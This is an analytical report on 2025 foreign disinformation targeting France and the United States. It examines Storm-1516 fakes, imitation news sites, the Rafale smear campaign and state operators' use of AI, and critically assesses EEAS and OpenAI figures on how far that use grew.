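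The shift from American to European funding of Ukraine's defence also fits this explanation. The 2026 review by Huet and colleagues cites figures from the Kiel Institute, a German think tank, showing that American aid fell by 99% in 2025, while European military aid rose 67% above its average for 2022 to 2024. Over the same period, NewsGuard's count of Storm-1516 stories about the United States fell from 11 to one. But the American election had also ended, so the operators would probably have lost interest even if American aid had continued.

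The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because Macron often talks about Ukraine. If he had spoken about it every seven days and the operators had released their five stories on random days, the chance of all five appearing within six days after a speech would be (6/7)⁵, or 46%. If he had spoken only every 30 days, the chance would be (6/30)⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. The timing is therefore strong evidence only if such statements were rare, and they probably were not in early 2025, when Trump was backing away from Ukraine and Macron was stepping up French military support.

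Analysts also have some freedom to choose which events they match to a fake story. Huet and colleagues call the timing of one German story notable because it appeared two days before parliament approved more aid for Ukraine. Almost any date will fit if the story can come before or after the event, and the event can be a speech, a visit, a meeting or a vote.

To show that French support caused the attacks, researchers would first have to list all of Macron's relevant statements without looking at the fakes, and decide how many days may pass between a statement and a fake. They could then check whether fakes followed statements more often than expected by chance, and how many statements were not followed by one. They would also need to know how long a fake takes to prepare, since Storm-1516's operators may have to find an actor, forge documents and set up a website. If that takes a month, a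 speech cannot have caused them to make a video that came out six days later, though it may have affected when they released it. Leaked instructions from the operators would be better evidence than this analysis of timing.

The amount of military aid given to Ukraine does not explain why France had more incidents than Germany. Germany gave 9 billion euros in 2025, more than any other country, and held a national election, but it had fewer incidents and fewer Storm-1516 stories than France. Macron's public role might explain the difference, since he argued for sending European troops to Ukraine as peacekeepers. However, Britain was also a prominent supporter of Ukraine and had only 36 incidents, although an EU service may watch Britain less closely.

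The officer's claim that other networks follow Storm-1516 is hard to reconcile with Operation Overload's output. NewsGuard found only 45 Overload videos about France and Germany in 2025, out of more than 700 in total. Overload's operators evidently prioritized Moldova and Armenia, regardless of what Macron was saying.

### France's own weak points

Another explanation is French domestic politics. Marin's *In the crosshairs* argues that Moscow sees France as NATO's "soft underbelly", with low trust in state institutions, frequent protests, and strong far-right and far-left parties that criticize support for Ukraine. By the end of 2025, polls suggested that the candidate of the far-right National Rally would win more than half the vote in the second round of the next presidential election. The party had borrowed 9.4 million euros from a Russian bank in 2014, and it opposed much of the government's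 Ukraine policy. On this view, Russia had more to gain from weakening Macron than from weakening the leader of a country whose policy was unlikely to change.

Marin also points to the few billionaires who control much of the French media, some of whom promote right-wing and Russia-friendly views. CNews, a television channel in Vincent Bolloré's group, employs the former head of RT France as a columnist. Such outlets could help a false story enter public debate, though that would not show that they had worked with the people who created it.

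These conditions help explain why France is a frequent target, but they changed too slowly to account for a sudden increase in the winter of 2024–25. They are also compatible with the first explanation, since Russia may attack France because of its support for Ukraine and choose themes that exploit French divisions. A French official who tracks these operations told Huet and colleagues that the operators "read our press" and have a fairly nuanced understanding of French debates.

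A third possibility is that the attacks were preparation for the 2027 presidential election. VIGINUM reported that Storm-1516's operations up to March 2025 targeted Western leaders mainly around elections. But Macron cannot run for a third consecutive term, so smears of him could hurt only his allies in 2027. They would be more useful for weakening his authority while he is still in office.

### What the fakes were about

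The table lists the best-documented Russian fakes of 2025 about France, with what researchers have established about AI. The first seven come from Storm-1516.

| Story | First appeared | Form | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamists threaten Notre-Dame | January | Video | Not established |
| Brigitte Macron abused a pupil | Early February | Video | Yes, a face swap |
| Macron had an affair with a man | 28 March | Video | Not established |
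| Officials plan to arrest far-right leaders | April | Article with a forged chat | On the site's other articles |
| Armenia's leader bought a villa with French aid | 29 May | Article on a fake news site | On the site's other articles |
| France will bury nuclear waste in Armenia | 25 June | Articles on two fake sites | On the French site's other articles |
| France sold its energy company to a Ukrainian | 24 July | Article on an imitation of a broadcaster's site | On articles across the network |
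| France and its allies plan to partition Ukraine | 2025 | Forged army map | None reported |
| France will send 2,000 soldiers to Ukraine | October | Statement by Russian intelligence | None reported |

Huet and colleagues call the scandals "AI-fabricated" in the title of their report, but they describe the technique only for the video about Brigitte Macron. Storm-1516 had hired actors in the past, so it may not have used AI to make the other videos.

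Of the 21 Storm-1516 stories about France that NewsGuard found between January 2025 and February 2026, ten attacked the president or his wife. The February video presented Lionel Torres, a real former pupil of Brigitte Macron, as her victim, though he had made no such accusation. The operators had earlier accused Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president in 2024, in the same way, by impersonating one of his real former students. Anyone who checks such a story can find that the connection between the two people is real.

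Another story claimed that a surgeon who had evidence of Brigitte Macron's supposed gender transition was found dead in June 2025. It built on an older false rumour that she was born male, so the operators did not have to introduce the idea to readers. Other stories claimed that Emmanuel Macron had lost a testicle in a jet-ski accident, had an IQ of 89, and ran a "political assassination squad" to silence his critics. The first two appeared on sites that imitated the newspaper *Le Journal du Dimanche* and the far-right site Fdesouche.

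None of these stories mentions Ukraine. If they were a response to French support for the country, they were meant to damage the man who promoted that policy rather than argue against it. The French official who spoke to Huet and colleagues explained the choice of subject more simply, saying that sex and crime attract more views.

**Migrants and Islamists.** The Notre-Dame video contained a threat against a cathedral that had reopened only in December 2024, after the 2019 fire. Like the false confession by a migrant from Chad, it encouraged fear of Muslims and foreigners, already a theme of French politics.

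Some provocations of this kind happened offline. In 2025, someone left nine pigs' heads outside mosques, and French officials suspect that foreign actors ordered it. The act resembles earlier cases. In autumn 2023, people painted about 250 blue Stars of David on walls in Paris, and in May 2024 others painted red hands on the city's Holocaust memorial. Marin writes that the perpetrators in these cases came from Moldova, Bulgaria or Ukraine and received between 50 and 200 euros each, and that the French authorities attributed the acts to the FSB. Fact-checkers cannot expose photographs of such acts as fakes, because the photographs are genuine and the deception concerns who ordered the acts and why.

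**The war in Ukraine.** The forged army map showed France and its partners dividing up Ukraine. It could persuade Ukrainians that their allies were exploiting them and make French aid look like a land grab. According to the EEAS, unattributed Telegram channels spread fake maps, letters and screenshots of this kind as evidence for their claims.

In October, the SVR made a claim that was easier to believe, that 2,000 French troops would soon leave for Ukraine and that hospitals in France were preparing for casualties. TASS reported the claim, and pro-Kremlin accounts repeated it on Telegram, X, Facebook and YouTube. France's defence ministry connects the timing with a warning by General Fabien Mandon, the head of the armed forces, that the country should prepare for war. Macron had also openly discussed sending troops after a ceasefire, so the story exaggerated a real policy. The claim is one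 of the better examples of a link with French support for Ukraine because both its content and its timing fit.

Two other stories made support for Ukraine look like a French scandal. One was about the supposed purchase of Milleis Banque. The other was that the French state had sold its controlling stake in EDF, the national electricity company, to the Ukrainian politician Oleksiy Chernyshov. Both suggested that corrupt Ukrainians were taking over French assets.

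**Protests and political crises.** In spring 2025, a French court convicted Marine Le Pen, the National Rally's leading figure, of embezzlement and barred her from running for president in 2027. She appealed. In April, a fake news site called *Le Quotidien Français* reported that officials were preparing to arrest her and three other far-right politicians, Marion Maréchal, Sarah Knafo and Florian Philippot. Its evidence was a forged WhatsApp conversation among officials at the Paris court. The story built on a real ruling to suggest that the government was using the courts against the whole opposition.

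There is less evidence about protests. The French official told Huet and colleagues that Storm-1516 exploits farmers' protests, and the EEAS says that Russian and Chinese operators used demonstrations throughout the year to make countries look chaotic. But the best-known French fakes of 2025 concern the Macrons, migrants and Ukraine. Operators can exploit a protest by spreading real footage of burning cars through fake accounts. Such posts are less memorable than a scandal about the president, so researchers may have written about them less.

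### The fake French news sites

In April 2025, Storm-1516's operators were already building a large network of websites posing as French local media, though Huet and colleagues noted that month that France had not yet faced one. Such networks were one of Storm-1516's usual tools. It had used 171 of these sites before the American election of 2024 and 102 before the German election.

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) identified 141 fake French news sites, which the operators registered between February and June using at least 43 throwaway email addresses. In October, NewsGuard (2025) counted 139 French-language sites created between February and August. The sites broke French law by naming either no owner or a company that did not exist. AI wrote many of the articles, and Recorded Future thinks the operators ran language models on their own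 servers.

John Mark Dougan, whom VIGINUM holds responsible for the wider network, told NewsGuard that he had never heard of the French sites but had no doubt about "the accuracy and quality" of their news.

From March 2025, the operators also hosted copies of some sites at addresses that combined the names of two others. If someone took down one address, the same articles would remain available at another. One site, Courrier France 24, published videos made to look like television news, with its own logo and graphics.

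In July, the operators began to rely more on imitations of real media, which can look credible at once, without the months of ordinary articles an invented newspaper needs to look established. They registered tvfrance2.fr on 22 July and made it look like the site of France Télévisions, the public broadcaster. The story about EDF appeared there two days later. Between June 2025 and February 2026, they also put the names of nine real French reporters, including some from *Le Monde*, *Le Figaro* and France 24, on false stories.

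The earlier networks appeared before the American and German votes, so the French sites are some evidence that the operators were preparing for French elections. But the operators used some of these sites within weeks, so they were not only saving them for 2027.

Some of that early use had little to do with Ukraine. France has become one of Armenia's main Western partners as Armenia's relations with Russia have worsened. On 29 May, one of the sites claimed that the Armenian prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had used French development aid to buy a villa in Marseille. On 25 June, the fake site Courrier France 24 accused the French nuclear company Orano of planning to bury waste in an Armenian national park. Two days later, a site imitating Armenia's Green Party repeated the accusation, citing "French media reports" and linking to Courrier France 24. Recorded Future concludes that the operators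 probably wanted to divide the two countries. Such stories could raise France's total in the EEAS's ranking even if they were meant for Armenians.

### Russian campaigns against France in Africa

Russia was working against France in Africa before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It wanted influence in countries where France had long been the dominant foreign power, and the Wagner Group, Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenary company, offered their governments an alternative to French troops. Marin writes that Alexander Malkevich, a close associate of Prigozhin, directed efforts to turn Africans against Operation Barkhane, the French military mission against jihadists in the Sahel, which ended in 2022. Malkevich also called on people in France to join protest marches. These campaigns cannot have begun as punishment for the aid France gave Ukraine after the invasion.

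By 2025, the operators had linked the war in Ukraine to conflict in Africa. According to the EEAS, content that depicts Ukraine as an accomplice of African terrorists also presents Russia as a source of stability and points out that EU countries support Ukraine. This makes France, as one of those countries, appear to share responsibility for terrorism in Africa. Russia can therefore attack France's standing there without inventing a separate story about French troops or companies.

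The content usually starts with Russian state media or state-linked outlets such as African Initiative. Sputnik Africa and RT's French service translate statements by Russian and African officials and by supposed experts, some of whom represent Wagner. Local pages and accounts then repeat the material on Facebook and X, often with alleged leaks or pictures taken out of context. In 2025, Meta disrupted two campaigns in Africa in which local people had worked for hire, probably for clients in Russia. The EEAS does not say whether either campaign targeted France, and it reports no particular use of AI in the African campaigns.

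African media also helped launder stories that attacked France at home. A day after a YouTube video claimed that Macron had had an affair with a man, the news sites SeneNews and ActuCameroun published the story. In this case the story passed through African media on its way to France and other audiences, and African readers were not necessarily the target.

The EEAS has not published how many of France's 107 incidents took place in Africa. If many did, France's high rank reflects Russia's rivalry with France outside France more than attempts to influence French voters. That would also help explain why France had more incidents than Germany, which has no comparable military or colonial history in the Sahel.

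### The campaign against the Rafale

French officials told *The Economist* that Russia, Iran, Israel and pro-Chinese actors all targeted France, and that the pro-Chinese actors were promoting economic interests. The best-known example followed four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Pakistan, which flew Chinese-made planes, claimed to have shot down five Indian aircraft, including three Rafales. General Jérôme Bellanger, the head of the French air force, said he had seen evidence of three Indian losses, including one Rafale, the first known to have been lost in combat.

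Social media posts then exaggerated the plane's failure. French officials described doctored pictures of wreckage, AI-generated content and video game scenes that users passed off as combat, according to *France says China used embassies to undermine sales of French fighter jet*, an Associated Press report in The Independent. French researchers found more than 1,000 accounts, created as the fighting broke out, that promoted the idea that Chinese technology was superior.

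These posts praised Chinese weapons and could help China's arms industry, but French military officials said they had been unable to link the posts directly to the Chinese government. Pakistan had its own reasons to celebrate a victory over India, and some users may have shared the images out of national pride or for attention.

The evidence about Chinese diplomats is stronger. A French intelligence service found that defence attachés at Chinese embassies had told foreign officials that India's Rafales performed badly and had recommended Chinese weapons instead. France learned of the meetings from the countries the attachés had approached. China's defence ministry called the allegations "groundless rumors and slander". Criticising a competitor's plane in a private meeting is normal in arms sales, but it is harder to distinguish from manipulation if the attachés knew their claims were false.

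The claim about AI images is also less certain than early reports suggested. In November 2025, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, wrote that China had used fake accounts to share AI-generated and video game images of supposed wreckage, as Arab News' *China ran campaign to discredit French Rafale fighter after India-Pakistan conflict* reported. The commission's *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025) replaced that passage with one that mentions mislabelled photographs and video game clips but no AI images, and acknowledges errors about what French intelligence had said. It still states that China "actively participated" in the campaign, and it cites new sources, including an open post by *China Daily*, a state newspaper, claiming that at least three Indian jets had crashed. China's open role is therefore better documented than its alleged use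 of fake accounts. AI-generated images may well have circulated, as French officials said, but the commission no longer attributes them to China.

Indonesia, which had already ordered 42 Rafales, was one of the main countries the Chinese attachés approached. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission says they failed to persuade it to stop buying the French plane. In October, Indonesia confirmed that it would also buy 42 Chinese J-10s. Its defence ministry had earlier said it would consider reports of the J-10's performance against India, and the commission suggests that some of those reports may have come from the disinformation campaign. But according to Arab News, a J-10 had shot down at least one Rafale, and that alone could have interested a buyer.

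## What drew incidents to the United States?

The EEAS ranked the United States fifth among the targets of 2025, with 51 incidents, but did not publish a list of them. It attributed about 35 incidents worldwide to China, alone or together with Russia, so at least about 16 of the 51 were the work of Russia or of actors it did not name.

Cases published by fact-checkers, research groups and AI companies show that in 2025 the operators exploited the closure of the US aid agency USAID, the protests in Los Angeles, the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk and the tariff dispute with China. Americans were already arguing about all four. Outsiders cannot tell which of these cases are among the 51.

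The United States played three roles in these campaigns. It was a target when the content attacked its government, politicians or reputation, and the EEAS ranking measures only this role. It was an audience when operators wrote for Americans, whatever the subject. It was also a source of influencers who spread the content, sometimes without knowing where it came from.

### Why did Russia turn towards Europe?

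In 2025, Russian campaigns shifted from a joint focus on the EU and the United States towards Europe. They kept "some room for manoeuvre", according to the EEAS, and treated the United States inconsistently.

The most obvious explanation is the change in American policy on Ukraine. With American aid almost gone, Russia had less to gain from attacking the US government and more to gain from attacking the European governments that were now paying for Ukraine's aid. NewsGuard counted fewer Storm-1516 stories about the United States, which fits this explanation, but the end of the presidential election could also explain the drop.

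That count also covers only stories about the United States. Two prominent Russian falsehoods that circulated among Americans in 2025 were about Ukraine: that USAID had paid film stars to go there, and that Ukrainians had killed Kirk. Russia may have lost interest in spreading stories about the United States while still wanting to influence Americans. This would make sense because the United States could restore the aid it has cut, and public hostility towards Ukraine makes that harder.

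Russia's inconsistency towards Trump's government was clearest in June 2025. Russian outlets sided with Trump against the protesters in Los Angeles. That month, Russian state messengers also joined those of Iran and China in accusing the United States of involvement in Israel's strikes on Iran, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research project of the German Marshall Fund. Russia wanted better relations with Trump but was also Iran's partner, so its messengers praised or attacked his government depending on the subject.

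Russian operators also remained able to return to American subjects. Storm-1516 acquired a new group of websites for American audiences in 2025, and the Social Design Agency kept running fictitious news outlets aimed at Americans.

### The fake E! News video

On 5 February 2025, as the Trump administration was putting nearly all of USAID's staff on leave, a video appeared that imitated a report by the entertainment channel E! News. Its makers claimed that the agency had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine, including $20 million to Angelina Jolie and $5 million to Sean Penn (Ahmed, 2025, *No, USAID didn't pay Hollywood actors millions of dollars to visit Ukraine*, PolitiFact). E! News told PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization, that the video was not authentic. Ben Stiller said he had paid for his own trip, and Penn's lawyer said the same of Penn. The Ukrainian fact-checking site StopFake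 noted that Jean-Claude Van Damme had never made an official visit to Ukraine during the full-scale invasion.

*False claims USAID paid celebs to visit Ukraine* (Atkinson, 2025) reports that Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. both shared the video. Musk was helping to dismantle USAID at the time, and the video added specific sums and famous names to the case he was already making against the agency. People outside the network rarely reshare Operation Overload's videos. If this was one of them, much of its success came from being shared by Americans with large followings.

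The evidence that the clip came from Russia is good but incomplete. BBC's *False video claims Hollywood stars were paid by USAID to visit Ukraine* reported that it had the hallmarks of a Russian operation the BBC had investigated before. Olga Robinson of BBC Verify said the operation impersonates media outlets and often spreads anti-Ukrainian stories, according to Check Your Fact's *No, E! News Did Not Report USAID Paid Celebrities Millions* (2025). Her description fits Overload. The head of Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation also said that Russians had made the video. But a matching style is weaker evidence than shared accounts or servers, because anyone can put a broadcaster's logo on a clip.

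It is unclear whether the makers used AI. Overload's operators often use synthetic voices, but they could have made a video like this with captions and ordinary footage.

All three American roles appear in this case, since the video attacked an American agency, took up a domestic American dispute and spread through prominent Americans. Musk and Trump Jr. shared it, but nothing suggests that they acted as proxies or knew its origin, so sharing it did not make them part of a foreign operation.

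### The Los Angeles protests

Protests against immigration raids began in Los Angeles on 6 June 2025. Arab News reported that NewsGuard had found around 10,000 posts and articles about them from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-affiliated sources. This figure measures how much attention those sources gave the protests, not how many false claims they made, and international news outlets would have covered the protests in any case.

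The German Marshall Fund's *Thinning the ICE* reports that Russian state media portrayed the city as a war zone and the protesters as violent rebels. RT blamed former President Joe Biden's border policy and mocked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, for suing over the deployment of the National Guard. It also reports that Portal Kombat's sites carried similar material. One of them, Pravda Trump, published an interview in which Sergei Markov, a former adviser to Vladimir Putin, said the United States was in a civil war between its coasts and its interior. Another English-language site published an interview with Viktor Bout, a convicted arms dealer, who called the protests a planned American version of Ukraine's 2014 Maidan uprising.

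Chinese outlets paid less attention to the quarrel between the parties. They showed an Australian journalist being hit by rubber bullets and quoted Newsom's criticism of Trump. They also accused the United States of hypocrisy, because American politicians had praised the Hong Kong protests of 2019. This contrast fits a wider EEAS finding that the most common aims of incidents it attributed to Russia were to distort facts and divide societies, while the most common aim of those it attributed to China was to dismiss criticism.

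Much of the false material originated in the United States, so Russian outlets had little need to invent their own. Sputnik suggested that someone was delivering pallets of bricks to the protest sites, and illustrated the claim with a picture that the American actor James Woods had also shared. The photograph was real, but fact-checkers traced it to a construction site in New Jersey. RT and Sputnik also echoed an American conspiracy theory that the financier George Soros was paying the protesters. The German Marshall Fund's analysis mentions no AI-generated content.

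*Pro-Trump in English, Anti-Trump in Spanish*, Olavarría's investigation for the fact-checkers of Factchequeado, found that in English RT and Sputnik stigmatised immigrants and spread theories about a plan to bring down Trump. In Spanish, the two outlets criticised his immigration policy and presented the protests as a reaction to the raids. Experts told Factchequeado that Russian operations often take both sides to deepen divisions.

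A simpler possible explanation for the contradiction is that the editors merely wanted to please each audience. Most Spanish speakers live outside the United States, and criticism of Washington is likely to be popular with many of them. To show an intention to divide Americans, researchers would need evidence that the Spanish articles were meant for Latinos in the United States, such as targeted advertising or internal instructions.

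### The killing of Charlie Kirk

Kirk, who led the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA, was shot dead on 10 September 2025. Within hours, Russian accounts were amplifying conspiracy theories and warnings of civil war, according to Arab News' *Foreign disinformation about Charlie Kirk’s killing seeks to widen US divisions* (2025), which carried an Associated Press report. The explanations differed according to each country's interests:

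- Russian voices blamed the Ukrainian government.
- Pro-Iranian groups blamed Israel and said someone had framed the suspect.
- Bots linked to Beijing presented the killing as proof that the United States was violent and dysfunctional.

The Russian version blamed Ukraine for Kirk's killing and claimed the motive was his opposition to military aid for Ukraine, which was real. Al-Monitor's *US adversaries stoke Kirk conspiracy theories, researchers warn* (2025) reported that no evidence linked Ukraine to the killing. The story could turn Kirk's many admirers against Ukraine, whose supporters in Washington had already lost influence.

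Researchers disagree about China's part. By 18 September, NewsGuard had counted more than 6,000 mentions of the killing in Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-controlled media. But the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), a Canadian research group, found that Russian state-affiliated actors gave the event disproportionate and conspiratorial coverage, and that China did not. The findings are compatible if Chinese state media mostly reported the news while covert accounts spread smears. The Canadian group's comparison is better evidence on state media, because a mention can be an ordinary news item, but it provides little evidence about bots.

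Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, said that bots from Russia, China and elsewhere were trying to encourage violence. China's *Global Times* rejected the accusation, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy. The *San Mateo Daily Journal* reported that posts calling for retaliation had 43 million views on X, but that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which counted them, could not say which posts came from abroad. The figure therefore does not support Cox's claim.

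The foreign content that researchers could identify had a small audience. A video by an RT commentator got 46,000 views in a week, while one posted the same day by the conservative influencer Benny Johnson got more than 780,000, according to the public radio station WYSU (2025). At least one Russian bot network also failed to attract attention with incendiary claims about the shooting. Its accounts were automated, but AI did not necessarily write their posts.

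Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told the station that foreign campaigns struggle to get attention when everybody is discussing the same event. This may help explain why the E! News video did better. Thousands of Americans were already offering theories about Kirk's death, but few could produce a video that looked like a television report claiming USAID had secretly paid film stars.

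### Chinese accounts that argued both sides

The best evidence of covert Chinese activity aimed at Americans comes from OpenAI, which can compare what users asked ChatGPT to write with what later appeared online. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes three operations that probably began in China and one that was probably Iranian. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) adds another Chinese case, which used X accounts created in late 2025.

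The table gives OpenAI's findings. The ratings use the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (activity that stays on one platform and does not spread) to 6.

| Operation | Likely origin | Content concerning the United States | Use of AI | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneer Review | China | Comments for and against closing USAID | Comments, a TikTok channel's name, video subtitles | 3 at most |
| Uncle Spam | China | Posts for and against tariffs | Posts and profile pictures | 2 |
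| VAGue Focus | China | Posts by invented journalists, requests for information | Posts, biographies, translations | 2 |
| Tech and Tariffs | China | Attacks on Trump's trade and technology policies | Comments and cartoons | 1 |
| Storm-2035 | Iran | Criticism of Trump's immigration policy | Short posts in Spanish and English | 1 |

Uncle Spam's operators wrote posts on both sides of the tariff debate, often in the same session. They also invented American veterans who criticised the Trump administration, and used ChatGPT to design a "Veterans for Justice" logo for one of them. When Meta first described these operators in 2022, they were posting during the Chinese working day, when most Americans were asleep. In 2025 they asked ChatGPT for the best times to post, and for code to collect user profiles and lists of followers from X and Bluesky. Most of their posts on X still got few likes or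 none.

Sneer Review's operators both praised and criticised the closure of USAID in comments on TikTok and X. Some comments argued that the closure was necessary because tariffs had caused economic hardship. Posts from the main X account typically had about 10,000 views, but the operators wrote many of the replies themselves, so real users may account for little of this engagement. Americans were only one of several audiences, and other comments attacked a Taiwanese video game and a Pakistani activist.

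OpenAI thinks Uncle Spam was probably meant to exploit existing divisions, not to promote an ideology. The posts support this view because they argued both sides of the tariff debate, and an operator who wanted Trump to lift the tariffs would have no reason to defend them. But the operators may also have cared about volume. The users behind Sneer Review, another operation, had ChatGPT write a performance review describing their work setting up and running it. If Uncle Spam's operators were judged by output, arguing both sides would have let them produce more posts, whether or not the posts divided anyone.

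The Tech and Tariffs campaign targeted the United States, but much of its intended audience lived elsewhere. Its operators asked for cartoons that showed Trump but never China or its leader, Xi Jinping, and for comments accusing the United States of bullying and betraying its allies. They also wanted texts in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan.

The EEAS found at least 50 AI-generated Spamouflage cartoons that portrayed the EU as subordinate to the United States. The cartoons attacked both, but they seem better suited to embarrassing Europeans than to persuading Americans. The EEAS also reports that Chinese messengers used the change in American trade policy to call for closer cooperation between China and the EU, especially around the EU-China summit in July. A dispute between Washington and Beijing could therefore raise the American incident count through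 content written for Europeans.

VAGue Focus was closer to espionage. Its operators posed as journalists and consultants. They translated messages offering $2,000 an hour for interviews about American economic policy, and others offering to buy classified documents. They also polished a letter to a US senator about a nomination. OpenAI could not confirm that they sent the letter or the offers.

In a campaign described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), Chinese operators also invented people living in the United States, including Chinese immigrants, to encourage a real influencer who criticised the country. OpenAI said the tactic appeared to be new. It costs less than paying the influencer and leaves no payments to trace.

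OpenAI can see only how people use its own models, so its reports miss operators who use Chinese models such as DeepSeek. The company also has a stake in the subject, because accounts connected with the Tech and Tariffs network targeted it with the false claim that hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data. Those posts were public on X, however.

### GoLaxy's files on American politicians

A research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy, a Beijing company, in 2010. In April 2025, Brett Goldstein, an adviser at Vanderbilt University, received a link to 399 pages of what appeared to be the company's internal documents, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. The documents describe a system that collects social media data, builds psychological profiles and creates AI personas to talk to particular people.

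The files included profiles of more than 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 members of Congress. The Record says that all 117 were Republicans and that the company had also profiled thousands of right-wing influencers. *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a passage from Goldstein's essay with his colleague Brett Benson, but the passage does not give the members' party.

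The documents are evidence of interest in Americans, but not of a GoLaxy campaign against them. Goldstein and Benson wrote that the company's active operations appeared to be confined to the Indo-Pacific, and Defense One (2025) names Hong Kong and Taiwan as targets. A company that sells propaganda tools also has reason to exaggerate what they can do. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) reports that researchers found GoLaxy's fake accounts at an early stage of development, and that fully autonomous systems still seemed to be mostly in testing. The Record's description of the personas as "already operational" is therefore too strong, at least for the United States.

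GoLaxy denied collecting data on American officials. After *The New York Times* asked the company for comment, Goldstein saw pages disappear from its website, including a section on its relations with the government. The deletions suggest that GoLaxy wanted to hide those ties, but its clients do not prove that the state directed its work on Americans, and no public evidence confirms direct government control.

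Ohlberg places GoLaxy in a large Chinese industry that monitors and manipulates public opinion, mostly at home. Its customers include hospitals, universities and local authorities. Some of them want to control thousands of fake accounts on Western platforms because Chinese citizens and emigrants use those platforms. A Chinese bot on X may therefore not be aimed at Americans. Ohlberg notes that a shortage of staff with good foreign-language skills has held back operations aimed at foreign audiences. Generative AI could make such operations easier.

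### Iranian accounts posing as Latinos

Storm-2035's operators wrote to ChatGPT in Persian and asked for about a dozen posts at a time. On some X accounts, they posed as Latinos in the United States who opposed Trump's immigration policies. On others, they claimed to be Scottish, Irish or Venezuelan. Many of the accounts had profile pictures of young women whose phones or other objects hid their faces.

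The accounts posing as Latinos also praised Iran's army and claimed that its strength had forced Washington to negotiate. This made them less believable as people worried about immigration raids in their own neighbourhoods. An account that usually posted in English about Scotland once posted in Spanish about Gaza, probably by mistake. A typical post had between 150 and 350 views and no likes, shares or comments.

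OpenAI had already banned accounts belonging to this operation in August 2024. The operators returned, but there is no sign that they found an audience.

### What would a European count miss?

The EEAS concentrates on Russia and China, so its clearest omission is Iranian operations. Another is activity below the national level, since a European analyst could easily overlook a story in a local newspaper or a post about a state legislator. *The State(s) of Foreign Information Operations* (Sikora and Schafer, 2025) collects cases in which foreign actors targeted American states and local communities, including a Chinese operation aimed at candidates for lower offices. Social media featured in 34 cases, traditional media in 12 and fake news sites in eight. The study appeared in February 2025, so it offers little evidence about that year.

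Private approaches are even harder to count. If VAGue Focus's operators sent their offers as direct messages, the EEAS had no public post to record. OpenAI found some of the other operations only because it could see users' instructions to ChatGPT. American officials might once have filled part of this gap, but in 2025 the government closed several units that tracked foreign influence.

The count may also list some Russian stories for American readers under another country. The story about the film stars attacked Ukraine as much as USAID, and an analyst who recorded only Ukraine as its target would leave it out of the American figure. The count of 51 would then understate how often operators addressed Americans, even if it correctly counted attacks on the United States.

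The count could also overstate attacks on the United States, because it can include cartoons for Europeans and comments in Japanese that few Americans would ever see. The weight of X in the EEAS sample could raise the total further. These effects are unlikely to make up for the absence of Iran, local campaigns and private messages, so attacks on Americans were probably more frequent than the count indicates, though most of the covert operations that OpenAI exposed reached few people.

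## What was AI used for, and how much did its use grow?

The EEAS found AI-related techniques in 147 of the 540 incidents in 2025 (27%), up from 41 of 505 (8%) in the earlier period. The number of such incidents rose by 259%.

Over the same period, the number of incidents without a recorded use of AI fell by 15%, from 464 to 393. Operators may have started using AI for work they had previously done by other means, or analysts may have started noticing AI use they would previously have missed.

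Readers can easily mistake the total number of incidents for the number that involved AI. *Russia Scales Up Disinformation Operations with AI, New Report Shows*, a short item by Kohanets for the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, correctly gives the total as 540, but under a headline about AI. Analysts recorded no use of AI in almost three-quarters of those incidents.

The EEAS does not publish the number of incidents involving AI by country. From its totals alone, anywhere from none to all of the 107 incidents targeting France could have involved AI, and the same is true of the incidents targeting Moldova, Germany and the United States. Individual cases show that operators used AI against all four countries, but not which country was targeted with the most AI content.

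### How much of the increase is real?

Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, writes in her foreword to the EEAS report that the use of AI tools "has increased exponentially". Two totals are too few to show an exponential trend, and they are comparable only if analysts looked for the same things in both periods.

Operators may not have increased their use of AI. The previous report said that they probably used AI to write text, but that this was hard to confirm. The report on 2025 describes writing text as one of the main uses. If the EEAS's analysts became better at recognising AI text, or more willing to record it without firm proof, the count would have risen even if operators had changed nothing.

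The earlier figure of 41 looks low. The operators of DC Weekly, a fake American news site in the network now called Storm-1516, adopted a language model in September 2023, before the earlier period began. VIGINUM counted 65 Storm-1516 operations between August 2023 and the end of 2024, and sites filled with AI-reworded articles carried nearly all of them. If the operations were spread evenly, about 48 would fall within the earlier period. Counting each as an AI incident would put Storm-1516 alone above 41. The EEAS may not have recorded all 48, but the comparison suggests that it missed some AI text or defined AI incidents narrowly.

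But better detection is unlikely to explain the whole increase. If AI had already featured in 27% of incidents in the earlier period, about 137 incidents would have involved AI, and analysts would have missed 96 of them, or 70%. That is conceivable for text, which often leaves no trace of how it was written, but less likely for cloned voices and altered faces, which were easier to notice. Other researchers also found that Operation Overload's output grew quickly as its operators adopted AI tools.

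It is also unclear what the EEAS counts as AI use. It refers in one place to "AI-related" techniques and in another to the use of AI tools to produce or distribute content. Its diagram of these uses includes bot accounts, fake personas and material that operators "simply copy/pasted", none of which requires AI. The diagram also includes LLM grooming, in which an AI model is the target of the manipulation and not necessarily a tool for it. The EEAS does not say how many of the 147 incidents belong to each type.

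The use of AI almost certainly grew, but probably by less than the 259% increase that analysts recorded, because the earlier count seems to have missed more of it than the later one.

### How do analysts know that AI made something?

The EEAS does not give a rule for deciding that an item is AI-made, such as a minimum score from a detection tool. But it describes the signs that exposed several Chinese networks, and other researchers describe the signs they rely on. Some of these signs are much stronger evidence than others.

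| Sign | Example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to a language model, or its error messages, left in an article | DC Weekly; Falsos Amigos, a Chinese network of news sites | A model wrote or edited the text |
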